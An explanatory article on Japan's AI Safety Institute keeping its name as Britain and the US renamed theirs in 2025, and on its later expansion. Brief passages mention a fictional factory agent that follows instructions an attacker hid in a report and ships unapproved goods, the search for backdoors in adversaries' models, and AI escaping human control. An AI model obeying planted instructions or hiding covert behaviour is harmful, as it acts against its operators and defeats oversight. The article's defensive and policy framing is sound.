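# Japan's AI Safety Institute and the 2025 shift from "AI safety" to "AI security"

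## What did Britain and the United States change in 2025, and what was Japan's institute at the time?

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a government body that works out how to check artificial intelligence systems for danger. Japan set it up in February 2024, a few months after Britain and the United States announced institutes with the same name and much the same purpose. In 2025 both countries dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, while Japan kept it. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

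Governments use the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" loosely. "AI security" usually means protection against people who deliberately attack AI systems or use them to attack others. "AI safety" is broader and vaguer, and can include accidents, unfair treatment, loss of privacy and, in the most extreme case, systems that escape human control. J-AISI's definition of AI safety is broad enough to include security.

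### Why three governments founded such institutes

Britain set up its institute first. On 2 November 2023, at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent institute that would test the most advanced models before and after release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

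In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave several reasons for a state to test AI models when companies already test their own. Companies had no common standard for testing, and outsiders could not verify their results. Some tests, such as those bearing on national security, need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The department also said the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

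The department expected the first tests to cover four areas: abilities that could help criminals or weapon makers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. It listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under effects on society, and these became the contentious topics in 2025.

The US Department of Commerce announced the American institute the same week, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, to carry out duties under an executive order that President Biden had just signed. The institute was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for identifying AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to run tests.

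Japan came to AI safety through diplomacy. In May 2023, when Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on international rules for generative AI. The dates here are from the Japan AI Safety Institute's introductory slide deck, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024). The G7 agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023 and a broader policy framework that December. Later, 49 countries and regions joined a "Friends Group" supporting the process.

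A code of conduct does not itself test AI systems, though, and by the end of 2023 some in Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party thought the country was falling behind. In an urgent proposal of 14 December, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), the party praised the Hiroshima work but warned that the world was already moving beyond rule-making, citing the Bletchley summit and the new British and American institutes. A week later Kishida told the government's AI Strategy Council that Japan needed an organisation to research evaluation methods and create standards. Digital Watch reported in *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* that the new body might also accredit AI companies. That would have given it some leverage over them, but Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry did not include accreditation in the duties it published in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024)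 when the institute opened on 14 February 2024.

Japan openly modeled its institute on those of the United States and Britain. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a paper on the institute's planned work, the Cabinet Office wrote that Japan was founding it "like the US and UK" and attached a page on each. The British page reproduced all four testing areas, including effects on society.

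### J-AISI in early 2025

J-AISI is closer to a committee of ministries with a secretariat attached than to a free-standing agency. The secretariat sits in the IPA, a government information-technology agency. The Cabinet Office runs a liaison council above it, which brings the ministries together to settle government policy and was planned to meet two or three times a year. A steering committee under the institute's director handles the projects. *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), the institute's rules of March 2025, provides for the committee to meet about once a month and a smaller group of officials to meet about weekly.

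The membership of Japan's institute has grown. In December 2024, *AI safety initiative in Japan* (2024), by the institute's secretary general, Kenji Hiramoto, listed ten ministries and five related organisations. By May 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) listed twelve ministries and agencies, including the Cabinet Office and the ministries of health, agriculture and land. Those three ministries were not on the launch list. The five organisations are the IPA itself and four research bodies. The defence ministry, the police, the National Security Secretariat and the government's cybersecurity centre had seats from the beginning, so security officials were part of the institute well before Britain renamed its own.

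The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, does the job part-time. She told officials at the liaison council's first meeting that she would hold the post alongside her work as a data executive at the insurer Sompo Japan (minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨*, 2024). She said she was qualified because she had been a language-processing researcher, then a software developer and, at Sompo, a user. At the same meeting Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy, asked the ministries to lend staff to the institute. By 2025 many of the institute's staff were on secondment from government and private companies.

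The Japan AI Safety Institute says it has three roles: supporting the government by studying AI safety, evaluation methods and standards; serving as a hub where Japanese industry and universities can pool their knowledge; and working with related organisations at home and abroad. None of its listed tasks lets it inspect a company, block a model or impose a penalty. The British institute it was modelled on had no such powers either.

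Japan's institute had produced mostly guidance by then. In September 2024 it published a guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red teaming, which means testing a system by playing the attacker. It also published two "crosswalks", which matched Japan's guidelines for AI businesses with NIST's risk framework so that a company following one could see where it stood on the other. One of the secretariat's five teams dealt with security. Under the February 2024 plans, that team was to work on technology to counter disinformation, but by May 2025 its subject was attacks on AI systems and how to classify them.

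### Britain's change of name

Earlier in the week of the British announcement, on 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". The law firm Mintz, in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), summarised his priorities as American leadership in the technology, light regulation, AI free of "ideological bias" and growth that favours workers. More than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

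Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications": chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the wider national security community. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

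In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained the name change as a way to match public expectations. He said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as discrimination. He told them to test models from any country, open or closed, and to share the results with allies but not with the public. He also kept loss of human control among the risks to be studied and called it potentially "catastrophic". That is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "security", because humans could lose control of AI without anyone attacking them.

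Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He cited a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on "AI assurance", meaning ways of showing that a system can be trusted.

The main criticism of the change came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told journalists he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* has the fullest version of his statement. Birtwistle accepted that national security is an essential duty and welcomed action on crime, but he objected that harms the government had earlier promised to tackle might now be nobody's responsibility.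 He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Britain had commissioned, on how AI systems can amplify social and political biases.

In the government's announcement, Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since it was a taskforce, said that its "focus from the start has been on security". Kyle likewise said that the institute's work "won't change". In an interview that Brooksl reported, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

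The 2023 founding paper supports part of each side's case. Security was in scope from the start, and most of the planned testing concerned misuse, weak safeguards or loss of control, so Hogarth was right about the institute's main focus. But the paper also listed bias as an early priority, and the department had named the Ada Lovelace Institute among those whose work the tests would build on. The government's claim that nothing was changing is therefore hard to reconcile with its announcement that it was dropping bias. The practical loss depends on how much the institute had done on bias by February 2025, which is less clear. The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, reported that the institute's remit at the time still covered wider effects on society.

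The AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried about the new, closer ties to the defence ministry. The Center for Data Innovation, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), thought the government was still too focused on risk and should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI.

*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, describes Britain's shift as aligning with the new American priorities. The timing suggests that Britain may have wanted to please Washington, but Kyle never gave that as a reason. Britain also made its change almost four months before the United States did, so it had no new American name to copy, although *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (Axios, 2025) noted that members of Congress were already looking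 for one. A bipartisan bill that cleared committee in 2024 would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability".

### The American change

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and stay inside NIST. His tone was much sharper than Kyle's. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

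The list of tasks underneath is more sober than the quotation, and more informative. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It would help companies develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. So far this is recognisably the old institute. Other tasks had no counterpart in the 2023 announcement:

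- comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, and tracking the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems
- representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and helping to secure US "dominance" of international AI standards

The 2023 brief on authenticating AI-generated content is missing from the new list. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name.

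Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. They pointed out that OpenAI had asked in March for the institute to become a single "front door" to government, which is close to CAISI's first task. They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI plans and found that about 94% of civil society respondents stressed public interest, responsibility and safety. That finding is evidence of what those respondents wanted from AI policy in general, but it doesn't settle what CAISI would do. MacKenzie's description fits CAISI's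 testing of dangerous capabilities but is a poor fit for its trade and competition work.

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names but gave the institutes different priorities. Kyle narrowed an existing research programme towards national security and crime, and sent questions of fairness elsewhere in his department. Lutnick kept the national security testing but combined it with a service for industry and a campaign over international standards. Kyle deliberately kept loss of human control in the British programme, but it is not among CAISI's tasks. He told foreign partners that Britain would share testing with its allies, while the Commerce Department also wanted its centre to push back against foreign governments' rules. Japan had listed cooperation with both institutes among J-AISI's founding duties, and now had to deal with two partners with rather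 different aims.

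## Did Japan decide to keep the word "safety", and why might it have done so?

Japan's AI Safety Institute still had its original name in late 2026. The name appears on the cover of its July 2026 introductory slides and in its 16 October announcement of a first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart.

It is harder to establish whether anyone decided to keep the name. J-AISI's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, published on 31 March 2026, notes that the Network changed its name but gives no reason for J-AISI keeping its own. Murakami's slides from talks in July 2025 and May 2026 give none either. A minister or official may have explained it elsewhere, for instance in Japan's parliament. On this evidence, the name simply continued, and any motive has to be inferred from what officials said about other subjects.

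### How officials recorded the changes abroad

Japanese officials knew about the renamings but said little about them. In June 2025 Murakami showed a slide for the Japan AI Safety Institute describing each of the Network's members. It listed the British institute's 180 staff and its San Francisco office, but not the name it had used since February. A month later, in Murakami's *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて*, the British and American entries were unchanged, although by then both institutes had new names. This probably means very little, because the other members' entries hadn't changed either. Most likely, nobody had updated the slide.

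The first clear Japanese acknowledgement of the British and American institutes' new names came from Minoru Kiuchi, minister of state for science and technology policy, who briefed foreign journalists at the Foreign Press Center Japan on 30 July 2025. His slides, *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* (Kiuchi, 2025), trace the idea of AI safety institutes to the 2023 summit in Britain and give both new names, with dates, in a footnote. The next line says that Japan "also established an AI Safety Institute". The same slide still lists "the AI Safety Institutes in the U.K. and the U.S." as examples of J-AISI's foreign partners, and it does not explain why Japan's institute was now the only one of the three with "safety" in its name.

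By May 2026 Murakami had updated the Network slide. Murakami (2026) listed both renamings with their dates in *AISIの活動紹介* but did not comment on them.

The annual report also says that the scope of AI safety differs from country to country and that in the United States it has expanded "to include national security". J-AISI doesn't connect this remark to the creation of CAISI. But if its officials saw the American shift as a widening of AI safety rather than a departure from it, they had little reason to rename their own institute. The same report compares J-AISI's staff numbers with those of the "U.S. AISI (CAISI)", nine months after Lutnick retired the older name.

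J-AISI made one small change to its account of its origins. In a slide heading from August 2025, it credited its founding to the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Summit. By July 2026, it credited only the Hiroshima AI Process in the same heading. J-AISI may have been distancing itself from the British summit and its vocabulary, but it kept a link to the summit at the bottom of the slide, so it may only have shortened the heading.

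### A definition with security inside it

The best-documented difference between Japan and Britain is in what "AI safety" covers. J-AISI defines it as a state, based on a human-centred approach, that maintains:

- safety and fairness, to reduce the physical, psychological and economic risks to society from the use of AI
- privacy, to prevent inappropriate use of personal data
- security, against weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside
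- transparency, by making systems verifiable and providing appropriate information

These elements come from the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's general guidance for companies, which two ministries maintain. The guidelines have ten common principles. J-AISI's definition uses the first six (human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency) and leaves out the other four (accountability, education, fair competition and innovation).

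Britain's institute kept security and dropped bias and freedom of speech. Freedom of speech is not in J-AISI's definition, so Japan had nothing to remove. Bias, however, falls under fairness, and J-AISI relies on it heavily when it explains why safety matters. In both June and July 2025, Murakami showed the same four cases of serious harm, two of which involved bias and none of which involved an attacker: a hiring system that favoured men, a chatbot that gave a lawyer false material for a court filing, a chatbot whose conversations preceded a man's suicide, and image software that mistook people for gorillas.

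In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American group, described Britain's new priorities as harms with "a clear perpetrator". This description omits loss of human control, which Kyle had kept. The Center's main objection was that AI systems can also fail without anyone misusing them. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. J-AISI's four cases are mostly faults in the AI system itself.

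This definition may have kept the name in place, but that is an inference. It let J-AISI take on more security work without a new title. But Britain's institute had also worked on security while "safety" was in its name, and Kyle still changed the name. A government can want a new name for political reasons even when a broad definition makes one unnecessary. Still, a British-style change would have had greater drawbacks for J-AISI, because it would have had to disown fairness or use a title that described only one of the definition's six elements.

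### The Japanese words

The Center for AI Policy also pointed out that English is unusual in separating safety from security, and that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both. The ordinary Japanese word for safety, *anzen*, is written with the same two characters. But Japanese has also borrowed both English words, so Japanese officials have more terms to choose from than English-speaking officials do.

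| Word | Usual meaning | Use in J-AISI's documents |
|---|---|---|
| *sēfuti* | The English word "safety" | The institute's name, and the broad state that it defines |
| *anzen*, *anzensei* | Safety; the quality of being safe | One of the six elements of *sēfuti*, and also a general word for AI safety |
| *anshin* | Peace of mind | The confidence of people and companies that use AI |
| *sekyuriti* | The English word "security" | Another of the six elements: protection against attacks and weaknesses |
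| *anzen hoshō* | National security; literally, guaranteeing safety | Countries' strategies for AI, on one of Murakami's slides from May 2026 |

The institute's Japanese name is the English one written in Japanese script, and the title of its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), uses the same borrowed word for "safety", *sēfuti*. In Japanese, *sēfuti* refers to AI safety as a whole, while *anzensei* refers to the safety that is one of its parts. English uses "safety" for both, which looks odd.

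The British title would have been awkward to translate, because Kyle used "security" to cover both crime and national security. In J-AISI's documents, *sekyuriti* mostly refers to attacks on AI systems and cyberattacks made with AI, while *anzen hoshō* is used for defence and diplomacy. J-AISI also says in its annual report that "AI security" has no consistent definition, and gives this as a reason for holding meetings with experts on the subject.

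Murakami cares more about a different distinction, between *anzen* and *anshin*. In slides for the Japan AI Safety Institute in May 2025, and again in June, she defined *anzen* as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standards guide. *Anzen* in this sense allows tolerable risk and can be examined with evidence. *Anshin* is the absence of worry, which she called strongly subjective. A system could meet the definition of *anzen* and still leave its users anxious. Murakami concluded that technical means of using AI safely are not enough, and that people also need information that lets them use it without worry. For example, she thought consumers were entitled to know whether the right AI was making decisions about insurance payouts and subsidy applications.

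One pillar of the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024, the Cabinet Office's yearly plan for science and technology, promises *anzen* and *anshin* in AI. J-AISI's English slides (AISI Japan, 2025) translate this as "safety and security", but *anshin* means peace of mind. English readers comparing Japan with Britain could therefore mistake the phrase for an early sign of a turn to security.

Language can't be the whole explanation for the name, however, because Japanese officials use the word *sekyuriti* freely and the government could have used it to rename the institute. Murakami gave her May 2026 talk to a project building benchmarks for both the *anzensei* and the *sekyuriti* of generative AI. In December 2025, the prime minister instructed ministers to strengthen the "AI Safety Institute" and take every care over "AI *sekyuriti*".

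### Safety as a way to get AI used

Murakami's case for safety starts from Japan's economy. The population is shrinking and labour is short, yet Japan's labour productivity in 2023 was the lowest in the G7 and 23rd in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD has blamed slow investment in digital technology and automation. AI could help, but Murakami described Japanese companies as conservative, attached to precedent and slow to use it. She argued that ensuring AI is safe leads such companies to use it more and innovate more. In all three of her 2025 talks, she said that the greatest risk of AI is being too afraid to use it, and she ended the July talk with that point.

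She supported this with a 2025 survey by the Japanese foundation JIPDEC and the research firm ITR. It found that more than 45% of companies were using AI in their work, and that their main worries were information leaks and inaccurate answers. The survey is good evidence that companies are worried, but Murakami's argument also depends on safety guides easing those worries and on worried companies adopting AI after reading one. The survey doesn't show either.

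The two worries are also relevant to the institute's name, although Murakami didn't make this point herself. A leak is a security problem, but a wrong answer usually isn't, because it doesn't involve an attack. An institute that wanted to reassure these companies about both would find "security" too narrow.

US Vice President Vance had presented AI safety as opposed to AI opportunity, whereas Murakami saw safety as a means to opportunity. In June and July 2025 she placed Japan between the European Union, with its strict rules and penalties, and the United States, which was removing rules to encourage innovation. Japan's AI law promotes AI and has no penalties, so Japanese businesses had little reason to see the word "safety" in J-AISI's name as a threat.

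J-AISI has made the argument part of its official purpose. It says in its annual report that it will "both address risks and drive innovation" through AI safety, and in May 2026 Murakami said it aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Murakami's argument for safety is well documented, but it remains an inference that this is also the reason for the name. The inference is plausible because a government that presents safety as a route to growth gains nothing by dropping the word.

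### Strategy papers and inertia

A more mundane explanation is that the name was already written into government policy. The Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024, which predates both renamings and so can't be a response to them, made J-AISI the central institution for AI safety in Japan. The institute continued to cite that designation in 2025.

The government then replaced the 2024 strategy's heading on *anzen* and *anshin* in AI with one in the 2025 edition on *tekiseisei*, which Kiuchi's slides translate as "appropriateness". Under that heading, Kiuchi gave J-AISI the job of "investigating and analyzing AI appropriateness" and developing tools. The institute kept its name, but the new wording suggests that the name no longer matches current policy vocabulary very closely.

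J-AISI's structure may also have made a new name not worth the trouble. Britain put its institute inside one ministry, which brought decisions on policy and technology together, and a single minister could announce the new name in a speech. J-AISI answers to many ministries, and its name is in the title of its partnership agreement with related organisations. In its annual report, it calls itself a "virtual organization" and complains that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. No document connects any of this to the name. Still, it takes less evidence to support inertia than a deliberate choice, and inertia better fits Japan's silence about the name.

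### Other countries that kept the word

Like Japan, most Network members that founded an AI safety institute kept "safety" in its name. According to Murakami's May 2026 list, seven of the ten members had founded one. Britain and the United States had since renamed theirs, while Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and Australia had not. The European Union and France do similar work through bodies with other names, and Kenya is a member but has no institute on the list.

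South Korea's institute is the closest comparison, because its Korean name uses *anjeon*, the Korean reading of the characters for *anzen*. It still had that name in November 2026, shortly before its second anniversary, when its head, Kim Myung-joo, gave the interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (Kim, 2026). Kim wanted an AI safety system whose benefits ordinary people could feel. He reported the argument that if the state has chosen to become an AI society, people with new worries need somewhere to take them. That is close to what Murakami means by *anshin*.

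Inertia could explain why Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea kept the word "safety", since they all had their institutes before Britain renamed its own. Australia's choice is harder to explain that way, because it founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after the British renaming and five months after the American one.

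## Did the institute's work move towards security?

J-AISI's work did move towards security, but mostly from December 2025, well after the British and American institutes were renamed. During 2025, security was a regular but small part of its output. Then the government promised to double its staff, told it to learn to test AI models itself and drafted a mission for it that included national security. J-AISI kept its older work on fairness, data quality and industry, and much of the expansion is still only planned.

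### Output in 2025

J-AISI worked on security before Britain renamed its institute on 14 February 2025. Its founding plans included a security team, and it published its red teaming guide in September 2024. It held its first meeting with outside experts on AI security in February 2025 and published a survey of known attacks on AI systems in March. It almost certainly planned the meeting, and did much of the reading for the survey, before the renaming.

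J-AISI's annual report of March 2026 gives dates for most of its work over the following year. The main items are:

| Period | Security | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | First expert meeting; survey of known attacks; revised red teaming guide | Map of AI safety activities; revised evaluation guide; working group with industry |
| April–September 2025 | Second expert meeting; academic paper based on the survey | Vision paper for the working group; open-source evaluation tool |
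| October–December 2025 | Third expert meeting | Report on AI's effects on society; benchmark project; memorandum with Anthropic; data-quality guide |
| January–March 2026 | Fourth expert meeting; incident-response guide | International forum on trustworthy AI; guides for companies' chief AI officers |

The survey gathers attacks that researchers had described in published papers. Japan's communications ministry used it as reference material at the first meeting of its own subcommittee on AI security. Eleven IT industry groups joined the expert meetings from the second one onward. The meetings' agenda covered protecting AI systems against cyberattack and finding weaknesses in wider social systems that contain AI.

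J-AISI's 2025 work was mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers. This is a narrower kind of security than Britain's, as Kyle's list was mainly about people using AI to hurt others.

The incident-response guide of January 2026 is harder to classify. It starts from the assumption that some AI incidents will happen whatever a company does, and sets out how to limit the damage along the whole supply chain. Murakami illustrated the problem with a fictional factory whose AI agent reads an outside report, follows instructions an attacker hid in it, and ships goods nobody approved. An attacker causes this incident, but a company would need many of the same procedures if the agent had simply made a mistake.

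Much of the rest was practical help for companies. The evaluation tool, which J-AISI released for free in September 2025, turns the institute's guides into tests and data sets that a business can use on its own system. J-AISI planned to run the tests with existing open-source software, such as the British institute's Inspect, and to concentrate on adding its own checks, such as whether a developer tracks where its data came from. About ten companies then joined a task force to improve the tool. More than 30 organisations took part in the industry working group, which has subgroups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking products against a standard). J-AISI staff also helped draft international and Japanese standards.

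In February 2025, Britain dropped bias from its institute's programme. J-AISI, by contrast, published a report that October which widened its research from AI's direct effects on users to AI's effects on society.

The annual report names four priorities: evaluation methods, standards and certification, international cooperation, and industry. Security is not one of them, and the report lists the expert meetings under "other" activities. Of the nine items under evaluation methods, three deal with attacks or incidents. The headings show how J-AISI ranked its work, though counting documents is a poor measure of effort.

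The memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, dates from 29 October 2025. J-AISI described it in general terms as cooperation towards a trusted AI ecosystem. It mattered more in 2026, when officials planned for J-AISI to test advanced models, starting with those of companies that had signed such memoranda.

### The December 2025 expansion

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, citing growing public anxiety about the safety of AI, told the cabinet's AI headquarters to strengthen the institute drastically. Her instruction appears in Murakami's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (2026). She told two ministers to aim for a staff of 200, on a par with Britain, by bringing in people from industry, universities and every ministry. She also told them to take every care over "AI security".

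Her party, the Liberal Democratic Party, published a more detailed plan the same day, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). The party wanted J-AISI to become a body that the world's AI developers would ask to test their most advanced models before release. J-AISI would rely on other agencies and private firms at first and build its own capacity later. The party also wanted it to get better at evaluating cybersecurity, because AI was starting to be used for both attack and defence. The party proposed increasing the staff from 30 to 60, with people sent from every ministry, and paying experts above civil service levels.

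The cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan four days later. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages. The plan used the British AI Security Institute's size as a benchmark and included a promise to double J-AISI's staff "immediately". J-AISI was also meant to be able to work beyond the safety of AI models, both on security measures and, outside security, on judging whether AI is "appropriate" in a broader sense.

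Recruitment was slower than planned. J-AISI still had about 30 people in March 2026, including part-timers, no more than in December. By J-AISI's own figures, Britain's institute had about 200 and CAISI about 60. In May Murakami still described 60 as a planned size. J-AISI's slides of July 2026 give no headcount, so the March figure appears to be the latest.

J-AISI has cited a general shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil service pay as obstacles. Funding may be another, but this is difficult to judge because neither the party's proposal nor the Cabinet Office document gives J-AISI's budget. The proposal relied on a supplementary budget without naming a sum, and in April the Cabinet Office was still looking for ways to give J-AISI stable funding.

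In March J-AISI had six teams: strategy and planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and utilisation (which worked with industry). By July it had three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Security kept its own team, while several other specialisms lost theirs and were presumably absorbed into the new evaluation team. This suggests that security became a higher priority, but the slides don't show how many people work in each team.

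### A mission that includes national security

A government working group met three times in February and March 2026 to decide what a larger J-AISI should do. According to the Cabinet Office's April paper on the outcome, J-AISI would have three aims: to spread trustworthy AI products by acting as an information hub, to make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards, and to deter events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property.

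The third aim was contentious. One participant said it was debatable whether J-AISI should handle national security, and thought it should only give technical support. Others doubted that it had enough people to reassure the public, help businesses and advise the government at once. In May Murakami presented the mission as still under consideration. In one version, J-AISI would only "contribute from the technical side" to deterring threats, which is close to what the first participant wanted.

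The April paper gives J-AISI four kinds of work: setting criteria for evaluating AI, testing AI, collecting and analysing information, and leading international cooperation. Most of the security work comes under testing. J-AISI would assess whether new AI models could be seriously misused, collect reports of AI incidents, and share them with the defence ministry, the National Security Secretariat and the national cybersecurity office. Some staff would need security clearances.

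The information work is much broader. J-AISI would give technical help when the government investigates harm under Japan's AI law. The paper's examples of harm include deepfakes, copyright infringement and discrimination in education and hiring. Japan, unlike Britain, kept discrimination on the list when it added national security.

In a separate draft, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office called J-AISI an indispensable "public third-party body" that checks AI from an expert and neutral standpoint. This role would be a large change for an institute that had mostly written guides to help companies check themselves.

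### The "Japanese model"

In March and May 2026 Murakami showed a slide comparing how countries approach AI and national security. As she described it, Britain and the United States build their governments' own ability to test AI, to secure a technical advantage. The EU relies on its AI Act and market rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source software and research communities to get safe AI into use.

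Murakami's "Japanese model" combines government testing with tests made jointly with industry. Companies, researchers and officials first agree on what a safe system should be able to do, then build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to measure it. J-AISI runs models against these benchmarks in its own testing environment. Officials use the results to inform policy and, where necessary, to help write voluntary rules or binding law. J-AISI launched a project to build such benchmarks in October 2025, and Murakami told the project's members in May that their work would be the foundation of J-AISI's testing.

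This approach suits a small institute. Its thirty staff cannot know how AI fails in hospitals, factories and banks unless the companies working there tell them. Companies may also trust tests they helped to design.

Building benchmarks jointly has two obvious drawbacks, neither of which Murakami's slides address. First, companies would help write tests that some of them will later have to take. Second, jointly built benchmarks are poorly suited to the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, because the tests can contain sensitive knowledge. In 2023, Britain gave that as a reason for testing inside government. J-AISI would probably need private tests as well, and the April plan for security clearances suggests that officials expect it to handle secret material.

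### Mythos and the revised AI Basic Plan

By May 2026 Japanese officials were worried about a specific model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had withheld from general release because it was so capable at cyberattacks. Murakami told the benchmark project that the case showed advanced AI was beginning to exceed human speed and scale in finding software weaknesses and supporting attacks. She said governments therefore needed to test such models themselves, as the British institute was already doing.

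The government published a draft revision of the AI Basic Plan in June, six months after the original. It wrote the draft with Mythos in mind, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026), which relays a report by the news agency Jiji Press. In the draft, the government warned of a growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. The draft also covered disinformation and included support for technology that detects AI-generated content. The article doesn't mention J-AISI, but the April paper gives a clearer picture of the institute's expected duties.

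Neither that paper's section on J-AISI nor Murakami's March slides mention Mythos. The plans to test advanced models and prepare for AI cyberattacks existed before Mythos, so it cannot have been their source, though it probably made them more urgent.

### The plan to amend Japan's AI law

Japan's AI law took full effect in September 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), the law lets the government collect information, investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the law contains no penalties for refusing.

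Some did refuse. An official working group began reviewing the law on 28 October 2026, and its draft outline of 18 November said that certain companies had not cooperated with government inquiries, without naming them. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes the outline in detail. It proposed to put five things into law:

- a duty on providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures
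- a duty to report serious harm and to answer government requests for information
- powers for the government to recommend measures and to order them
- penalties for failing to report or to obey an order
- a larger role for J-AISI

A company would face a penalty only after ignoring the government, not merely for building a dangerous model or failing to protect it. The law would cover foreign companies if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. The outline left open how capable a model must be to fall under the law, how heavy the penalties should be and how far J-AISI's role should grow.

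A government panel set out the planned bill on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) emphasised the duty to prevent cyberattacks and said the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo's account, relayed in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), emphasised AI that departs from what its makers expect and goes out of control. The draft outline of 18 November covered both, along with terrorism using chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Like Britain's programme, the proposed law would therefore cover more than security in the sense of protection from attackers.

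None of the five items requires a company to hand over a model for testing before release. Google had asked the working group to avoid duties that apply before release. Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers and wanted one evaluation to count in several countries. Unless the final bill goes further, J-AISI will probably still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

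The British institute has the same problem. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but points out that the institute depends on companies' goodwill and that its access has been under threat. J-AISI will find it harder to win that goodwill because it has far fewer staff and no comparable record of testing.

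### Has J-AISI tested a frontier model?

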